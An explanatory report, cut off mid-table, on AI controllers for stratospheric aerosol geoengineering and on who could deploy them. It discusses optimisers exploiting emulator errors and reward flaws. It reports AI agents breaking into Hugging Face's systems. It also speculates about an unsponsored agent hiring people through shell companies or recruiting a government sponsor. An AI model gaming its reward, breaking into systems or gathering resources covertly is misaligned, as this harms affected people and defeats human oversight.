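The feedback mattered because the advance estimates were wrong. The team had based them on ten-year test runs, which are too short for the Southern Ocean to cool much. As a result, the estimates included far more sulfur in the Southern Hemisphere than it needed. They included steadily growing releases at 15°S, but the controller used that site very little. The team later calculated that the yearly increase in the even layer should have been about 0.008, not 0.011.

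Meeting the targets took 51 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide in the final year, more than three times what Pinatubo released. The average optical depth reached 0.52, compared with a peak of about 0.2 after Pinatubo in a similar model. Kravitz and colleagues doubt that the model is reliable at such doses and think it unlikely that anyone could validate it at that level before a deployment.

The controller also left some parts of the climate altered. Its targets were annual averages, but near the poles aerosols can cool only in the months when the sun is up, while greenhouse gases warm all year and most strongly in winter. To meet the annual targets, the controller overcooled the polar summers and undercooled the winters. Arctic sea ice in September grew beyond its 2020 extent. Global rainfall fell below its 2020 level but stayed above the pre-industrial one. For about 25 years, the tropical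 rain belt lay further south than in the run without aerosols, although the researchers didn't check whether the shift could be due to chance.

It is unclear how serious the remaining regional differences in temperature and rainfall are. The researchers report that none was statistically significant, but they had only one simulation. They also hadn't tested the sulfur controller in a second climate model. *Geoengineering as a design problem* (Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues, 2016) describes their test, in two models, of a simpler version that dimmed the sun by latitude. One of the climate responses had the opposite sign in the second model, and the feedback still corrected for it.

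The cold Arctic summers are a small-scale example of what a misspecified goal does. Nobody had asked for them, but the target did not include the seasons. The team knew that its choice of targets was open to question, and called deciding which objectives matter most "a task that we are not qualified to undertake".

Soldatenko and Yusupov (2017), in *On the Application of Optimal Control Theory to Climate Engineering*, got a starker result from a cruder model, which treats the Earth as a single box with one temperature. They looked for the smallest total use of aerosols (strictly, the smallest sum of squared reflectivity) that would return the temperature in 2100 to its 2020 level. The solution was to use very little for decades and then increase the amount exponentially towards the end.

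This happens because cooling in the box model is short-lived. With the model's constants, the cooling from a dose fades by almost two-thirds in about six years, so anything the programme sprays in 2040 is nearly useless for hitting a target in 2100. When the equations are solved for the highest-emission scenario, warming climbs to almost 3 °C above the 2020 level in the mid-2080s, then falls to zero in 2100 as specified. Any optimiser with that goal would find the same plan. A limit on temperature in the years before 2100 would rule it out, but someone would have to add that limit.

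### Letting a machine learn the strategy

The three-term rule gets harder to use as goals are added, because engineers have to work out by hand, from many test simulations, how each release point affects each target. Quan, Koll and colleagues say in *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning* that no algorithm has yet controlled more than three climate objectives at once, and that existing controllers hold regional temperatures fairly well but not regional rainfall. Lee, MacMartin and colleagues (2020), in *Expanding the design space of stratospheric aerosol geoengineering to include precipitation-based objectives*, added rainfall targets to the temperature ones and studied the resulting trade-offs.

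Reinforcement learning, the training by trial and error that Ng's letter mentions, is an alternative. The system learns which release point affects which temperature by trying different doses in a simulation, so nobody has to tell it.

Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold (2019), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem*, proposed this approach without yet having results. In their plan, the system would choose a dose for each of 73 bands of latitude once a year, with ten possible levels for each band. That makes 10⁷³ possible combinations a year, far too many to try, so they suggested methods for judging the bands partly separately. The reward for each year would be

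r = − max over all places of [ α_P |ΔP| + α_T |ΔT| ]

where ΔP and ΔT are the departures of local rainfall and temperature from their pre-industrial averages, and α_P and α_T are weights. The score depends only on the worst-affected place on Earth, so the system can't make up for ruining one region by perfecting the rest. This addresses one weakness of a single global target. It also gives an empty patch of ocean the same importance as a city, and Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold suggest that later versions could weight places by population density and by their ability to cope.

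Quan and colleagues published an experiment of this type in December 2025. They first tested their algorithm on a very simple climate model whose best aerosol pattern they could calculate exactly, and it found that pattern. They then connected it to an older, coarser kind of three-dimensional climate model with a simplified ocean. The simulation starts with 390 parts per million of carbon dioxide and abruptly doubles this to 780, which without aerosols would warm the climate by 2.67 °C in thirty years.

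Every month, a neural network received maps of how temperature and rainfall had changed, averaged over the previous five years. It then set the amount of aerosol at seven latitudes. The monthly reward was

r = − √[ (E_T / E_T*)² + (E_W / E_W*)² ]

E_T is the average size of the temperature error across latitudes, and E_W is the same average for rainfall minus evaporation. Dividing them by E_T* and E_W*, the errors that doubled carbon dioxide causes without aerosols, puts both on a common scale. A month identical to the present climate scores 0, and a month in which both errors are as large as they would be without aerosols scores about −1.4. The algorithm tries to raise the total score over thirty years.

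The untrained network, which chose aerosols at random, scored about −400. After 34 runs of thirty years each, or about a thousand simulated years, it reached −99, and more training didn't help. The researchers also tried a range of doses that were the same everywhere and didn't change over time, and the best of these scored −124.

That is a gain of 20 per cent over a very simple strategy. Quan and colleagues didn't compare the learned strategy with the three-term rule, so their results don't show which is better. They say future work needs to make that comparison. Like simpler strategies, the learned one overcooled the tropics and left extra warmth at the poles, though it restored the pattern of rainfall minus evaporation to roughly within its natural range.

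The amount of aerosol the network used depended on when it started. When the aerosols began at the same time as the carbon dioxide doubled, the network kept the haze almost constant, equivalent to about 15 million tonnes of aerosol worldwide. When they began about five years later, after the planet had warmed by 1.5 °C, the network started with about 23 million tonnes and reduced this to 15 million within ten years. It followed the same pattern when the goal was to cool only the tropics, but used less aerosol overall.

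A basic energy equation explains the difference:

C dT/dt = S(1 − α) − (a + bT) + F

The left side is the rate at which the climate stores heat, and C is its thermal inertia. The right side combines absorbed sunlight, heat escaping to space, and the forcing from carbon dioxide. If cooling starts together with the forcing, the operator can raise the reflectivity α just enough to keep the right side at zero, so the temperature stays constant. If the planet has already warmed, the same dose brings the temperature back only slowly, because the stored heat has to escape first. Each warm month reduces the reward, and a large dose at the start shortens the warm period.

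Quan and colleagues see a risk in starting solar geoengineering as an emergency measure. A programme that starts early, to prevent warming, can be moderate from its first day, but an emergency programme has a reason to begin with its largest dose, before anyone has been able to test the method gradually. The reward gives the AI no incentive to be cautious.

### Emulators and how an optimiser can exploit them

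An AI that learns by trial and error needs many trials. HadCM3, the model Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold chose, is fast for a climate model, but it still takes about 15 hours to simulate one year on a single processor thread, so a ten-year trial would take about six days. They therefore proposed an emulator, a neural network trained on 2,000 samples of HadCM3's output that would predict the next year in milliseconds.

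Emulators can be much simpler than that. MacMartin and Kravitz describe one that represents the global temperature response to a sudden, lasting change in sunlight with a single formula:

g(t) = μ [ 1 − e^(t/τ) erfc(√(t/τ)) ]

It treats the Earth as a very deep slab into which heat slowly soaks. The constant μ is the final temperature change, τ sets how quickly the temperature approaches it, and erfc is a standard function included in most mathematical software. Fitted to one detailed climate model, τ is 27 years, which gives 19 per cent of the final cooling after one year, 44 per cent after ten years and 74 per cent after a century. A laptop can work through thousands of aerosol programmes this way in seconds. Planet Parasol, a website that Andrew Ng helped to create, lets the public try out aerosol programmes with an emulator.

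An emulator also allows a different kind of control, called model predictive control, in which the computer plans several decades ahead, carries out only the first step, measures the result and then plans again. MacMartin and Kravitz think the eventual controller might work this way, since it could weigh the predictions of several models and stay within fixed limits.

Searching an emulator very hard for the best plan is dangerous because, even when the optimiser works as intended, it tends to pick plans that the emulator overrates. Suppose an optimiser compares 1,000 aerosol patterns that would all work equally well on the real Earth, and the emulator's prediction for each is off by a random amount, typically 0.1 °C. The pattern with the best prediction will look about 0.3 °C better than average, and all of that advantage is error. A stronger optimiser tries more patterns and so finds larger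 errors.

These places tend to lie far from the training data. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold planned to generate their samples in a way that discourages extreme patterns. This is sensible for accuracy, but it leaves the emulator with little basis for predicting the effects of an extreme pattern if the optimiser produces one. As a safeguard, they planned to rerun any finished strategy in HadCM3 or other full climate models. Engineers could go further by adding those runs to the training data and repeating the search, or by penalising plans for which the emulator's predictions are uncertain. Optimisation in general has this problem, but the geoengineering studies have not reported a case of it.

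Checking a strategy against a full climate model leaves some of the same uncertainty, because that model is also an approximation of the Earth. Climate models disagree by about a factor of two on how much cooling a given amount of sulfur produces. A strategy that does well in several independently built models is safer than one tuned to a single model, though the models could all share the same mistake.

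Quan and colleagues avoided the emulator but still had to fix a flaw in the reward. The score counted every departure from the target as an error, including natural year-to-year variation, so the algorithm could have raised its score by damping that variation, which was not the goal. Averaging over five years mostly prevented this, although when the task was to hold the climate steady, the trained system still scored slightly better than an undisturbed climate would.

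### Telling whether a change has worked

Natural variation is a more serious problem outside the simulation, because nobody can rerun a decade. Global temperature varies by roughly 0.1 °C from year to year, partly because of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. An extra million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year also lowers it by about 0.1 °C, but only after a long delay.

A simple calculation gives an idea of the wait. Say officials compare the average of n years before a change with the average of n years after it, and accept a difference only if it is at least twice its standard error. If d is the size of the effect and σ the usual year-to-year variation, they need

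n = 8 (σ/d)²

If the effect and the typical year-to-year variation are both 0.1 °C, detecting the effect takes eight years of data before the change in cooling and eight years after. In a region where temperature typically varies by 0.5 °C from year to year, detecting the same effect would take 200 years of data on each side. This illustrative calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the effect appears at once, that no other warming is under way, and that each year is independent of the last. MacMartin and Kravitz warn that the signal is weakest at regional scales and for variables such as rainfall, which are also among those that matter most to people.

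The feedback rule can't distinguish noise from a real error either. With the gains in the earlier example, an El Niño that made one year 0.15 °C too warm would add about half a million tonnes to the next year's dose, and half of that addition would remain until cooler years cancelled it. This is tolerable because the gains are small and the swings roughly even out. Noise would be a much greater handicap for a system trying to learn from the real climate. Quan's network needed about a thousand simulated years, whereas a real programme would supply one noisy reading a year with no chance to start again. Such a system would have to learn almost entirely in models.

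The haze is much easier to measure than its effect on the weather, so MacMartin and Kravitz suggest using two feedback loops. One would keep the haze's optical depth at its intended value, and a slower one would adjust that value as the climate record accumulates. Optical depth responds to a change in dose within about a year, so operators would find out fairly soon if the droplets were growing too large. They would still have to wait years to learn whether the intended value was right, and during that time the controller's measurements could look normal even if its goal was poor.

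### How far this is from operation

All of these controllers have run only in simulations. The 2019 review describes research on design, emulators and feedback as being at an early stage, and says full-scale testing before deployment is not an option. Quan and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. In their model, the network places the aerosol directly, the droplets have a fixed size, and no wind moves them. A real operator controls only how much gas leaves the aircraft, and where. The network also trained only on one sudden doubling of carbon dioxide, so its performance under a different emissions path is unknown.

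A modest amount of computing would close part of this gap. Quan and colleagues estimate that training in a state-of-the-art climate model would take about 3,000 simulated years, or roughly two months on 2,000 processors. A well-funded laboratory could do that now. Showing that the resulting strategy is safe would be harder, partly because people may not be able to interpret the neural network that stores it, and partly because reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee stable behaviour.

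The three-term rule is much closer to use, though it would still need the aircraft, which nobody has built. An engineer could write the rule in an afternoon and run it on an ordinary computer, and its operator could change the target by entering a different number.

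## Could an AI system, or someone using one, carry it out?

A controller only produces a list of doses, and someone has to deliver them. SRM360 estimates that one degree of cooling takes about 12 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year. Aircraft would have to release it about 20 kilometres up for as long as people wanted the cooling.

### Aircraft, sulfur and airfields

Getting the sulfur is the easy part. The world produces roughly 80 million tonnes a year, mostly as a by-product of refining oil and gas, and 12 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide contain only 6 million tonnes of sulfur.

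Reaching the altitude is much harder. Air 20 kilometres up is about 7 per cent as dense as air at sea level, so a heavy aircraft needs very large wings to stay up and engines that keep burning in thin air. Airliners cruise at 10 to 12 kilometres. Some reconnaissance planes reach 20, but they carry only a tonne or two. Smith and Wagner looked for an existing aircraft that could do the job with modifications and found none.

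Physics World describes the plane Smith and Wagner designed to carry molten sulfur. It weighs about as much as a large single-aisle airliner but has roughly twice the wing area and thrust, with four engines instead of two. The fuselage is short and narrow because the sulfur takes up far less room than passengers. They estimate that development would cost under $2 billion for the airframe and $350 million for the engines.

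The 2018 design starts with eight aircraft making about 4,000 flights a year. By year fifteen, just under 100 aircraft make about 60,000 flights and carry some 1.5 million tonnes, or 25 tonnes a flight. For one degree of cooling, planes that carried molten sulfur and burned it on board to make sulfur dioxide would have to lift 6 million tonnes a year. At 25 tonnes a flight, that means 240,000 flights a year, or about 660 a day, and around 400 aircraft working at the same rate. This larger fleet is a rough scaling of the 2018 design, not a published plan.

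### Ten states could build the fleet

In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) give the most thorough answer to who could run such a fleet. They ask who could make the planet 1 °C cooler by 2050 than it would otherwise be, acting alone and against serious opposition. They call this a PLUS deployment, for planetary, large-scale, uninterrupted and speedy.

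Horton and colleagues don't think anyone should carry out this scenario. They chose it because some influential commentators have proposed something close to it. It would cool the planet by about half a degree a decade, more than twice as fast as the planet is now warming. Cooling at that rate would have to start around 2030, which is hard to reconcile with SRM360's estimate that the aircraft would take at least two decades.

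The scenario needs one to ten million tonnes of sulfur a year and a fleet of anywhere from under a hundred to several hundred aircraft. Only a few companies could build them. Horton and colleagues list airframe makers such as Boeing, Airbus, Embraer and China's COMAC, and engine makers such as General Electric, Rolls-Royce and Safran. These companies depend on their home governments for contracts and political support, so they would be very unlikely to develop the aircraft without at least tacit approval. That leaves ten technically capable states: the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, India and Brazil.

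For the same reason, Horton and colleagues see little scope for a "greenfinger", a rich individual who decides to cool the planet. A billionaire could perhaps afford the planes, but the company that built them would still answer to a government.

Ten looks too high for the number of states that could do this without help. On the paper's lists, only the United States, China, Russia, France and Germany have both a leading airframe maker and a leading engine maker. Britain and Japan appear only for engines, and Canada, India and Brazil only for airframes. Each of the last five would have to buy the part it doesn't make or build up an industry to make it.

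The fleet also needs airfields in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres, but this requirement rules out few of the ten states. Six have access now, although Russia's depends on its base in Syria and on the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, staying in Africa. India may be close enough to the equator to operate from its own territory. Germany, Japan and Canada would have to negotiate access, but they are rich and influential enough to do so.

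### Only two could ignore everyone else

Anyone able to fly the planes could still be forced to stop by a stronger country. Horton and colleagues argue that only the United States and China could carry out a PLUS deployment against strong opposition, because they are far more powerful than any other state. Measured by purchasing power, China's economy in 2023 was 130 per cent of the size of America's, while the Soviet Union's in 1970 was 45 per cent. China spends about a third as much as America on its military, but much more than Russia, which is in third place. India's economy, the next largest, is less than half the size of China's.

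India is an example of a capable state that the United States and China could stop. Its large pharmaceutical industry relies on ingredients from China, which Beijing could cut off with little harm to itself. Its armed forces need Russian spare parts, and Russia increasingly depends on China. Its digital networks are vulnerable to attack by either superpower. Horton and colleagues conclude that India almost certainly couldn't go ahead if Washington and Beijing both objected.

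They expect a deployment to happen if both superpowers want it and not to happen if both oppose it. If the two disagree, they think the outcome is unknowable in advance and possibly dangerous. Neither government has an official position. Horton and colleagues test the pattern against three Cold War disputes over shared parts of the planet:

- **Antarctic research.** Both superpowers wanted it to continue. Argentina, Chile and Australia resisted a compromise over territorial claims, but they gave way once the Soviet Union had tacitly accepted it and the United States pressed them. The Antarctic Treaty followed in 1959.
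- **Nuclear tests in the atmosphere.** The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned them by treaty in 1963. France and China refused to sign, but both eventually moved their tests underground.
- **Project West Ford.** The US Air Force wanted to put hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The Soviet Union objected and threatened to destroy the belt by orbiting needles in the opposite direction. The first launch failed in 1961, and the second succeeded in 1963. The two sides later agreed that states should consult before such experiments, but without giving anyone a veto.

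Three cases are a weak basis for a general rule, and Horton and colleagues call their conclusions provisional. The nuclear case is also only partly reassuring, because France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, eleven and seventeen years after the treaty. A state that held out that long with an aerosol programme would cool the planet for more than a decade before giving way. West Ford supports the claim that one superpower can ignore the other's objections, but the needles weighed only tens of kilograms and burned up within a few years.

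The Salata Institute also found, in November 2026, that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature. Smith and Wagner sounded less restrictive in 2018, when they said that dozens of countries could fund their programme and that the technology wasn't particularly exotic. Both claims can be true, because many governments could pay for a fleet that they lack the industry to build. Much therefore depends on whether a country with money could buy the aircraft from one of the ten. Horton and colleagues excluded that possibility by asking only who could act without substantial help.

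They also leave open what happens if someone starts small. A state could release enough sulfur to measurably change the stratosphere worldwide, but little enough to claim it was doing its neighbours no significant harm. Any of the ten could do this, and the superpowers might not care enough to stop it. Once the programme was running, other governments might accept a larger one more readily, or turn against the idea.

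### Flying near the poles

The stratosphere is lower near the poles, so modified versions of existing aircraft could reach it. This removes the hardest engineering problem, but each tonne of material released there cools the planet less than it would in a global, high-altitude programme.

Wake Smith, who worked on both the 2018 design and the 2025 analysis, described the polar option in Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024). Northern flights would leave from airports such as Stockholm, St Petersburg and Anchorage, all of which would have to double in size. Southern flights would need one new airport in Chile and another in Argentina. One fleet could serve both poles by following the summer, because there is no sunlight to reflect during the dark polar winters.

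Smith put the additional cost at about $15 billion up front and concluded that only the largest economies could afford it. That seems too strict, since dozens of governments and a few individuals could find $15 billion over several years. Getting permission is probably harder than raising the money. The airports he names are in Sweden, Russia, the United States, Chile and Argentina, so an operator who followed his plan would need several governments to agree, including the United States and Russia, which are now on opposite sides of most disputes. The operator could choose other airports, but very little land lies far enough south.

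### Balloons

A small balloon can reach 20 kilometres without new engineering. Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, consider a programme of many such balloons, launched by environmental groups or individuals and perhaps tolerated or secretly sponsored by a state. They conclude that it is technically possible, economically feasible and potentially disruptive to international politics. Governments might find it too costly and complex to stop, because it would have no aircraft fleet they could ground.

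Cooling the planet with balloons would take a very large number of launches, however. A million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year cools the planet by about 0.1 °C. Delivering that much would take a billion launches a year if each balloon carried 1 kilogram, or ten million if each carried 100 kilograms. Ten million a year is about 27,000 a day, while the world's weather services launch fewer than 2,000 a day. A thousand groups would each have to launch 27 of the larger balloons every day, and a full degree of cooling would take ten times as many.

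The lifting gas is also a limit. A cubic metre of helium lifts about a kilogram, so lifting a million tonnes would take at least a billion cubic metres, roughly six times what the world produces in a year. Hydrogen is plentiful and lifts slightly more, but it burns easily, and volunteers would be handling it next to a toxic gas. Balloons could therefore produce a small cooling that was politically awkward and hard to trace to one culprit, but they look like a poor way to reach a temperature target.

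Releases by many independent groups would also be hard to steer. Most volunteers would probably live in the Northern Hemisphere, and haze in one hemisphere shifts the tropical rain belt. *Engineering and logistical concerns add practical limitations to stratospheric aerosol injection strategies*, by Hack, McNeill and colleagues, points out that most modelling studies assume an ideal deployment. The Debrief, a news site, reports that the researchers compared a coordinated programme with a "wild west" of separate countries and private actors. They found that success depends as much on governance as on physics.

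### Private companies

Make Sunsets, a start-up that sells cooling credits, is the closest thing to a private operator today. Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) reports the start-up's own unaudited figures for the start of December 2026. The company had $527,318 in cash, which it expected to last 13 months. Its November revenue was $10,328, about two-thirds less than in October, its first profitable month. Andrew Song, one of its two founders, moved to an advisory role in February.

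At Smith and Wagner's figure of $1,500 a tonne, all of that cash would pay to deliver about 350 tonnes, and the aircraft needed to do it do not exist. The company shows that a private group can release sulfur into the stratosphere and attract customers, but this is far short of being able to change the temperature.

Stardust Solutions is a more serious business, registered in the United States, with a laboratory in Israel, about 25 employees, and $75 million from investors. It is developing solid particles, made largely of silica, that it claims would reflect sunlight without the ozone damage and acid rain that sulfur can cause. Stardust estimates that the first phases of cooling would cost about $10 billion, more than 130 times what it has raised. Horton and colleagues note that solid particles involve greater scientific uncertainty than sulfur and need successful research before anyone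 could rely on them.

Stardust says it won't deploy the particles itself and wants governments to decide. *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026) sets out how several states might coordinate a programme that used engineered particles. Three of the four authors work at Stardust, so the paper is partly a case for the company's product. Janos Pasztor, a former UN climate adviser whom the company hired to report on its governance, has warned that weak rules could let a billionaire with close ties to a government, particularly the American one, start cooling the planet without international agreement. Such a person is a more plausible greenfinger than one acting alone, because the government would supply permission and airfields.

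### Musk's AI satellites

Elon Musk has come closest to publicly proposing that AI should control the planet's temperature. In November 2025 he wrote on X that a large constellation of solar-powered AI satellites could prevent global warming by making tiny adjustments to how much sunlight reaches the Earth. He returned to the idea in an August 2026 post, which Qazinform's *Scientists explore giant sunshade to cool Earth* reproduces. In it, electromagnetic catapults on the Moon, called mass drivers, would launch "sentient satellites" towards the Earth–Sun Lagrange points, where a spacecraft can keep pace with the Earth as it orbits the Sun.

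One design in a report from the Planetary Sunshade Institute, an American non-profit, would block about 1 per cent of sunlight and cool the planet by about 1 °C. It uses about 5,000 rotating satellites, each about 40 kilometres across, placed about 2 million kilometres from Earth. Together they would weigh nearly 70 million tonnes, about 1,500 times everything people have ever launched into space. At 100 tonnes per rocket, launching them would take 700,000 flights, or ten a day for about 190 years. This is why there is interest in building with material from the Moon, though no mass driver exists there to launch it.

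The institute thinks construction could begin in 20 to 40 years. It doesn't give a cost, but Chantal Cappelletti, a space engineer at the University of Nottingham, suggests tens of trillions of dollars. A cloud of reflective dust might need hundreds of times less material, but the idea is more speculative.

AI would have a fairly modest job in such a system. Exame's *Plano para resfriar a Terra prevê instalação de para-sol gigante no espaço* (2026) explains that operators could adjust the shading remotely by changing the angle of the satellites' blades. Keeping 5,000 spacecraft in position and tilting their blades is a large control problem, but ordinary automation already steers satellites, and the task doesn't require sentience. An advantage of the shade over a haze is that whoever controlled it could change the amount of sunlight almost at once.

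In his August post, Musk doesn't say who would choose the temperature or who could overrule the satellites, which is the most important part of a proposal to hand the task to AI. Owning a rocket company puts him in a different position from other rich individuals, but SpaceX depends on American government contracts and launch licences, so Horton and colleagues' argument about aircraft companies probably applies to it too.

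### What AI would change

Horton and colleagues admit that their list could be wrong if an unforeseen innovation let someone outside the established companies build suitable aircraft. AI is an obvious candidate, so the strength of their conclusion depends on which parts of the work AI could speed up.

An AI could probably speed up aircraft design, perhaps by searching through thousands of wing shapes and writing much of the engineering documentation. But design is only part of developing an aircraft. Even Boeing took about seven years to get the 787 from launch to its first airline customer, and much of that time went on building the factories, making the parts and testing the aircraft. Engines have to run for thousands of hours before anyone trusts them, and although an AI could suggest better tests, it couldn't make those hours pass faster.

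How much this matters depends on the role AI plays.

An AI **adviser** needs the least. It could compare plans, estimate costs and draft the case for a programme in every official language, which might shorten a government's deliberations by months. It could also make the case sound stronger than the evidence supports. But the government still has to be one of the ten countries, or be able to buy from one of them, and its own people still have to find the aircraft and airfields.

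An AI **controller** would take over a fleet that others had built. It could schedule hundreds of flights a day, allow for weather and maintenance, and move sulfur to the right bases, much as airlines and delivery companies already do with software. It would still need ground crews and permission from the countries whose airspace the planes cross as they climb. As long as people run the fuel depots and runways, anyone who controls one could interrupt the operation. This is the most practical way for an AI system to end up directing the climate, because its operators would give it the power to do so.

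The **AI-empowered actor** gains the most from the technology, though mainly on the smaller routes. An excellent AI might give a modest state a design for high-altitude engines, but the state would still lack the factories to make them. Balloons are simple, and the difficulty lies in organising thousands of launches. An AI could recruit volunteers, order supplies in small amounts, raise money and time the releases to suit the winds, though people or machines would still have to fill every balloon. It could also help a company the size of Stardust do work that once needed hundreds of people.

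A full-scale programme would be almost impossible to keep secret, however good the AI. In Physics World, Wake Smith says that even the first year's 4,000 flights would be far too many to hide. In the climate model that Kravitz and colleagues used, one degree of cooling needs a haze with an optical depth of about 0.19, which satellites would easily see. A very small release might pass for a minor volcanic eruption for a while, but it would do very little cooling.

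An **agent without a sponsor** would have to acquire everything the others are given. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Running a fleet is very different from breaking into a computer system, which needs only software and a network connection and can succeed before anyone notices. An aerosol programme needs factories, fuel, pilots or pilotless aircraft, and runways on some country's territory, and it has to keep them all for decades. Stolen passwords might get an agent money or a shipment of sulfur, but not 400 aircraft that nobody has built.

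Such an agent could hire people through a shell company, since most contractors never meet the client. That might work for balloons, or for a few flights near the poles. But an order for hundreds of specialised planes would go to one of a few manufacturers, whose governments would want to know who the customer was. The agent would do better to persuade a government that already had the industry to act as its sponsor. That government might need little persuading if its own country was getting dangerously hot.

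## Why might one actor go ahead alone, and how would others respond?

A government that had a fleet and feared the heat might still hesitate if most other countries objected. Researchers have described two reasons a government might go ahead anyway, neither of which requires bad intent. It might misjudge what is good for the world, or it might want a cooler planet than everyone else does.

### The unilateralist's curse

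*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet with sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the global temperature drops by almost a degree. All twenty want what is best for the world and disagree only about what that is.

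A single actor can start the programme, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, even if the average estimate is accurate. This is similar to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value and so pays too much.

Suppose the cooling would really do more harm than good, and each actor has a probability p of wrongly concluding the opposite. If the actors' errors are independent, the probability that at least one of N actors goes ahead is

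P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With ten actors and p at 10 per cent, each actor holds back with probability 0.9, and all ten hold back with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 per cent. With twenty actors it is 88 per cent, and with two it is 19 per cent. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether ten states could act alone or only the United States and China.

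These numbers are probably too high for real governments, which read many of the same climate assessments and would tend to make the same mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that an action's value doesn't depend on who takes it, but Japan might feel differently about an American programme and a Chinese one.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a principle of conformity, under which anyone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the curse. The actors could first share their evidence. They could also require a higher estimate of the action's value before going ahead. In one of the paper's examples, a lone actor should act whenever its estimate is above zero, but if four actors could each act, each should wait for an estimate at least one standard error above zero. Or they could vote and accept the result. If ten independent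 actors each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that six or more are wrong is about 1 in 7,000.

A common objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record does not clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember successes better than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse helped to balance them. Their best counterexample is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting that they "could do little harm", when many other people could have introduced them and hadn't.

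### Ten copies of one AI

Ten governments that rely on copies of the same AI system may all be relying on one shared judgement. If that judgement has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that any of them wrongly goes ahead is 10 per cent, compared with 65 per cent if they made independent judgements with the same error rate.

This is an improvement in one way, but when the copies make a mistake, all ten governments receive the same bad advice and none is left to object. With ten independent actors, about nine times out of ten when there is a mistake, only one or two of them are wrong and the others can object. Voting cuts the risk for the independent actors to 1 in 7,000, but for the copies it stays at 10 per cent.

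Real cases would fall in between. If five governments used one model and five used another, and the two models' errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would be 19 per cent. Copies of a single model might also produce different answers if their governments gave them different documents or asked different questions.

AI systems could have an advantage here, though. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can calculate the right threshold for acting. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people wrongly think the curse afflicts any group of agents. An AI system could allow for the curse in its own decision, but only if it knew how many others could act and how independent their judgements were. It would be too cautious if it mistook copies of itself for independent judges, and not cautious enough if it made the opposite mistake.

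### The free driver

The unilateralist's curse goes away if everyone learns the truth and agrees on it, but countries that accept the same forecasts can still want different temperatures.

Cutting emissions is expensive and helps everyone, so each country is tempted to let others pay, which economists call free riding. Wagner and Weitzman (2012), in *Playing God*, describe the opposite problem, in which aerosols are so cheap that one country, a "free driver", could decide to cool the planet for everybody. They thought a single disaster could prompt a country to do this, even if nobody had conclusively linked the disaster to global warming, because a frightened leader might skip the debate.

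Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, turns this into a model. Country i wants an amount of cooling xᵢ, and the planet gets a single amount y. Each country can add cooling at no cost, and nobody can take it away. The result is

y = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

The country that wants the most cooling sets the level for everyone, so the others get more than they want. They can choose not to spray, but that doesn't reduce the cooling.

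Weitzman then asks what amount of cooling would be best for everyone together. He assumes that each person loses λ for every unit of cooling above what they want and 1 − λ for every unit below. He suggests λ = ¾, which makes each unit of excess three times as bad as a unit of shortfall. He proves that the amount with the smallest total loss is then also the one that would survive a vote in which any increase needs three-quarters of the votes and any decrease needs only a quarter.

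Suppose five countries of equal population want 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5 °C of cooling. The totals below count one citizen from each.

| Who decides | Cooling | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| The free driver | 1.5 °C | 3.38 |
| A simple majority | 0.5 °C | 0.93 |
| Three-quarters vote | 0.2 °C | 0.70 |
| Everyone agrees to a ban | 0 °C | 0.75 |

Four of the five countries would vote for 0.2 °C over nothing, but only three would vote to go further. In this invented case, a complete ban is nearly as good as the vote, and both are far better than letting the free driver choose. If more countries were in danger from heat, the ban would look worse.

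Weitzman admits that his proposal is naive, since there are very few precedents for binding votes among states. His premise that any determined country with a medium-sized economy could cool the planet if unopposed also looks too broad now, because few states could build the aircraft. But his basic argument still applies if only two countries have fleets and they want different amounts of cooling.

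It applies directly to AI controllers, because a temperature target is a preferred amount of cooling. Suppose one controller aims for 1.5 °C of warming and another for 1.2 °C. When the second cools the planet below 1.5 °C, the first cuts its dose, eventually to zero, but it can't remove the other's aerosols. If the second controller's fleet is big enough, warming ends up at 1.2 °C, even if nobody planned that outcome.

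### Two controllers and one planet

*Idealized modeling of stratospheric aerosol injection deployment scenarios with two non-cooperative actors* (Määttänen, Ravetta and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when two actors spray without coordinating. Its climate model is very simple, with four boxes for the surface and deep ocean in each hemisphere and a formula for Indian monsoon rainfall. Greenhouse gas forcing rises to 4 W/m² over a hundred years, stays there for fifty and then declines slightly.

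Each actor has its own feedback controller, with proportional and integral terms but no advance estimate. Once a year the controller reads the one quantity its actor cares about and adjusts the dose, up to a limit that is typically 10 million tonnes of sulfur a year (20 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide). It has no information about what the other actor is doing. Every temperature goal is to return to the year 0 temperature.

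The researchers ran seven scenarios.

| What the actors do | Result |
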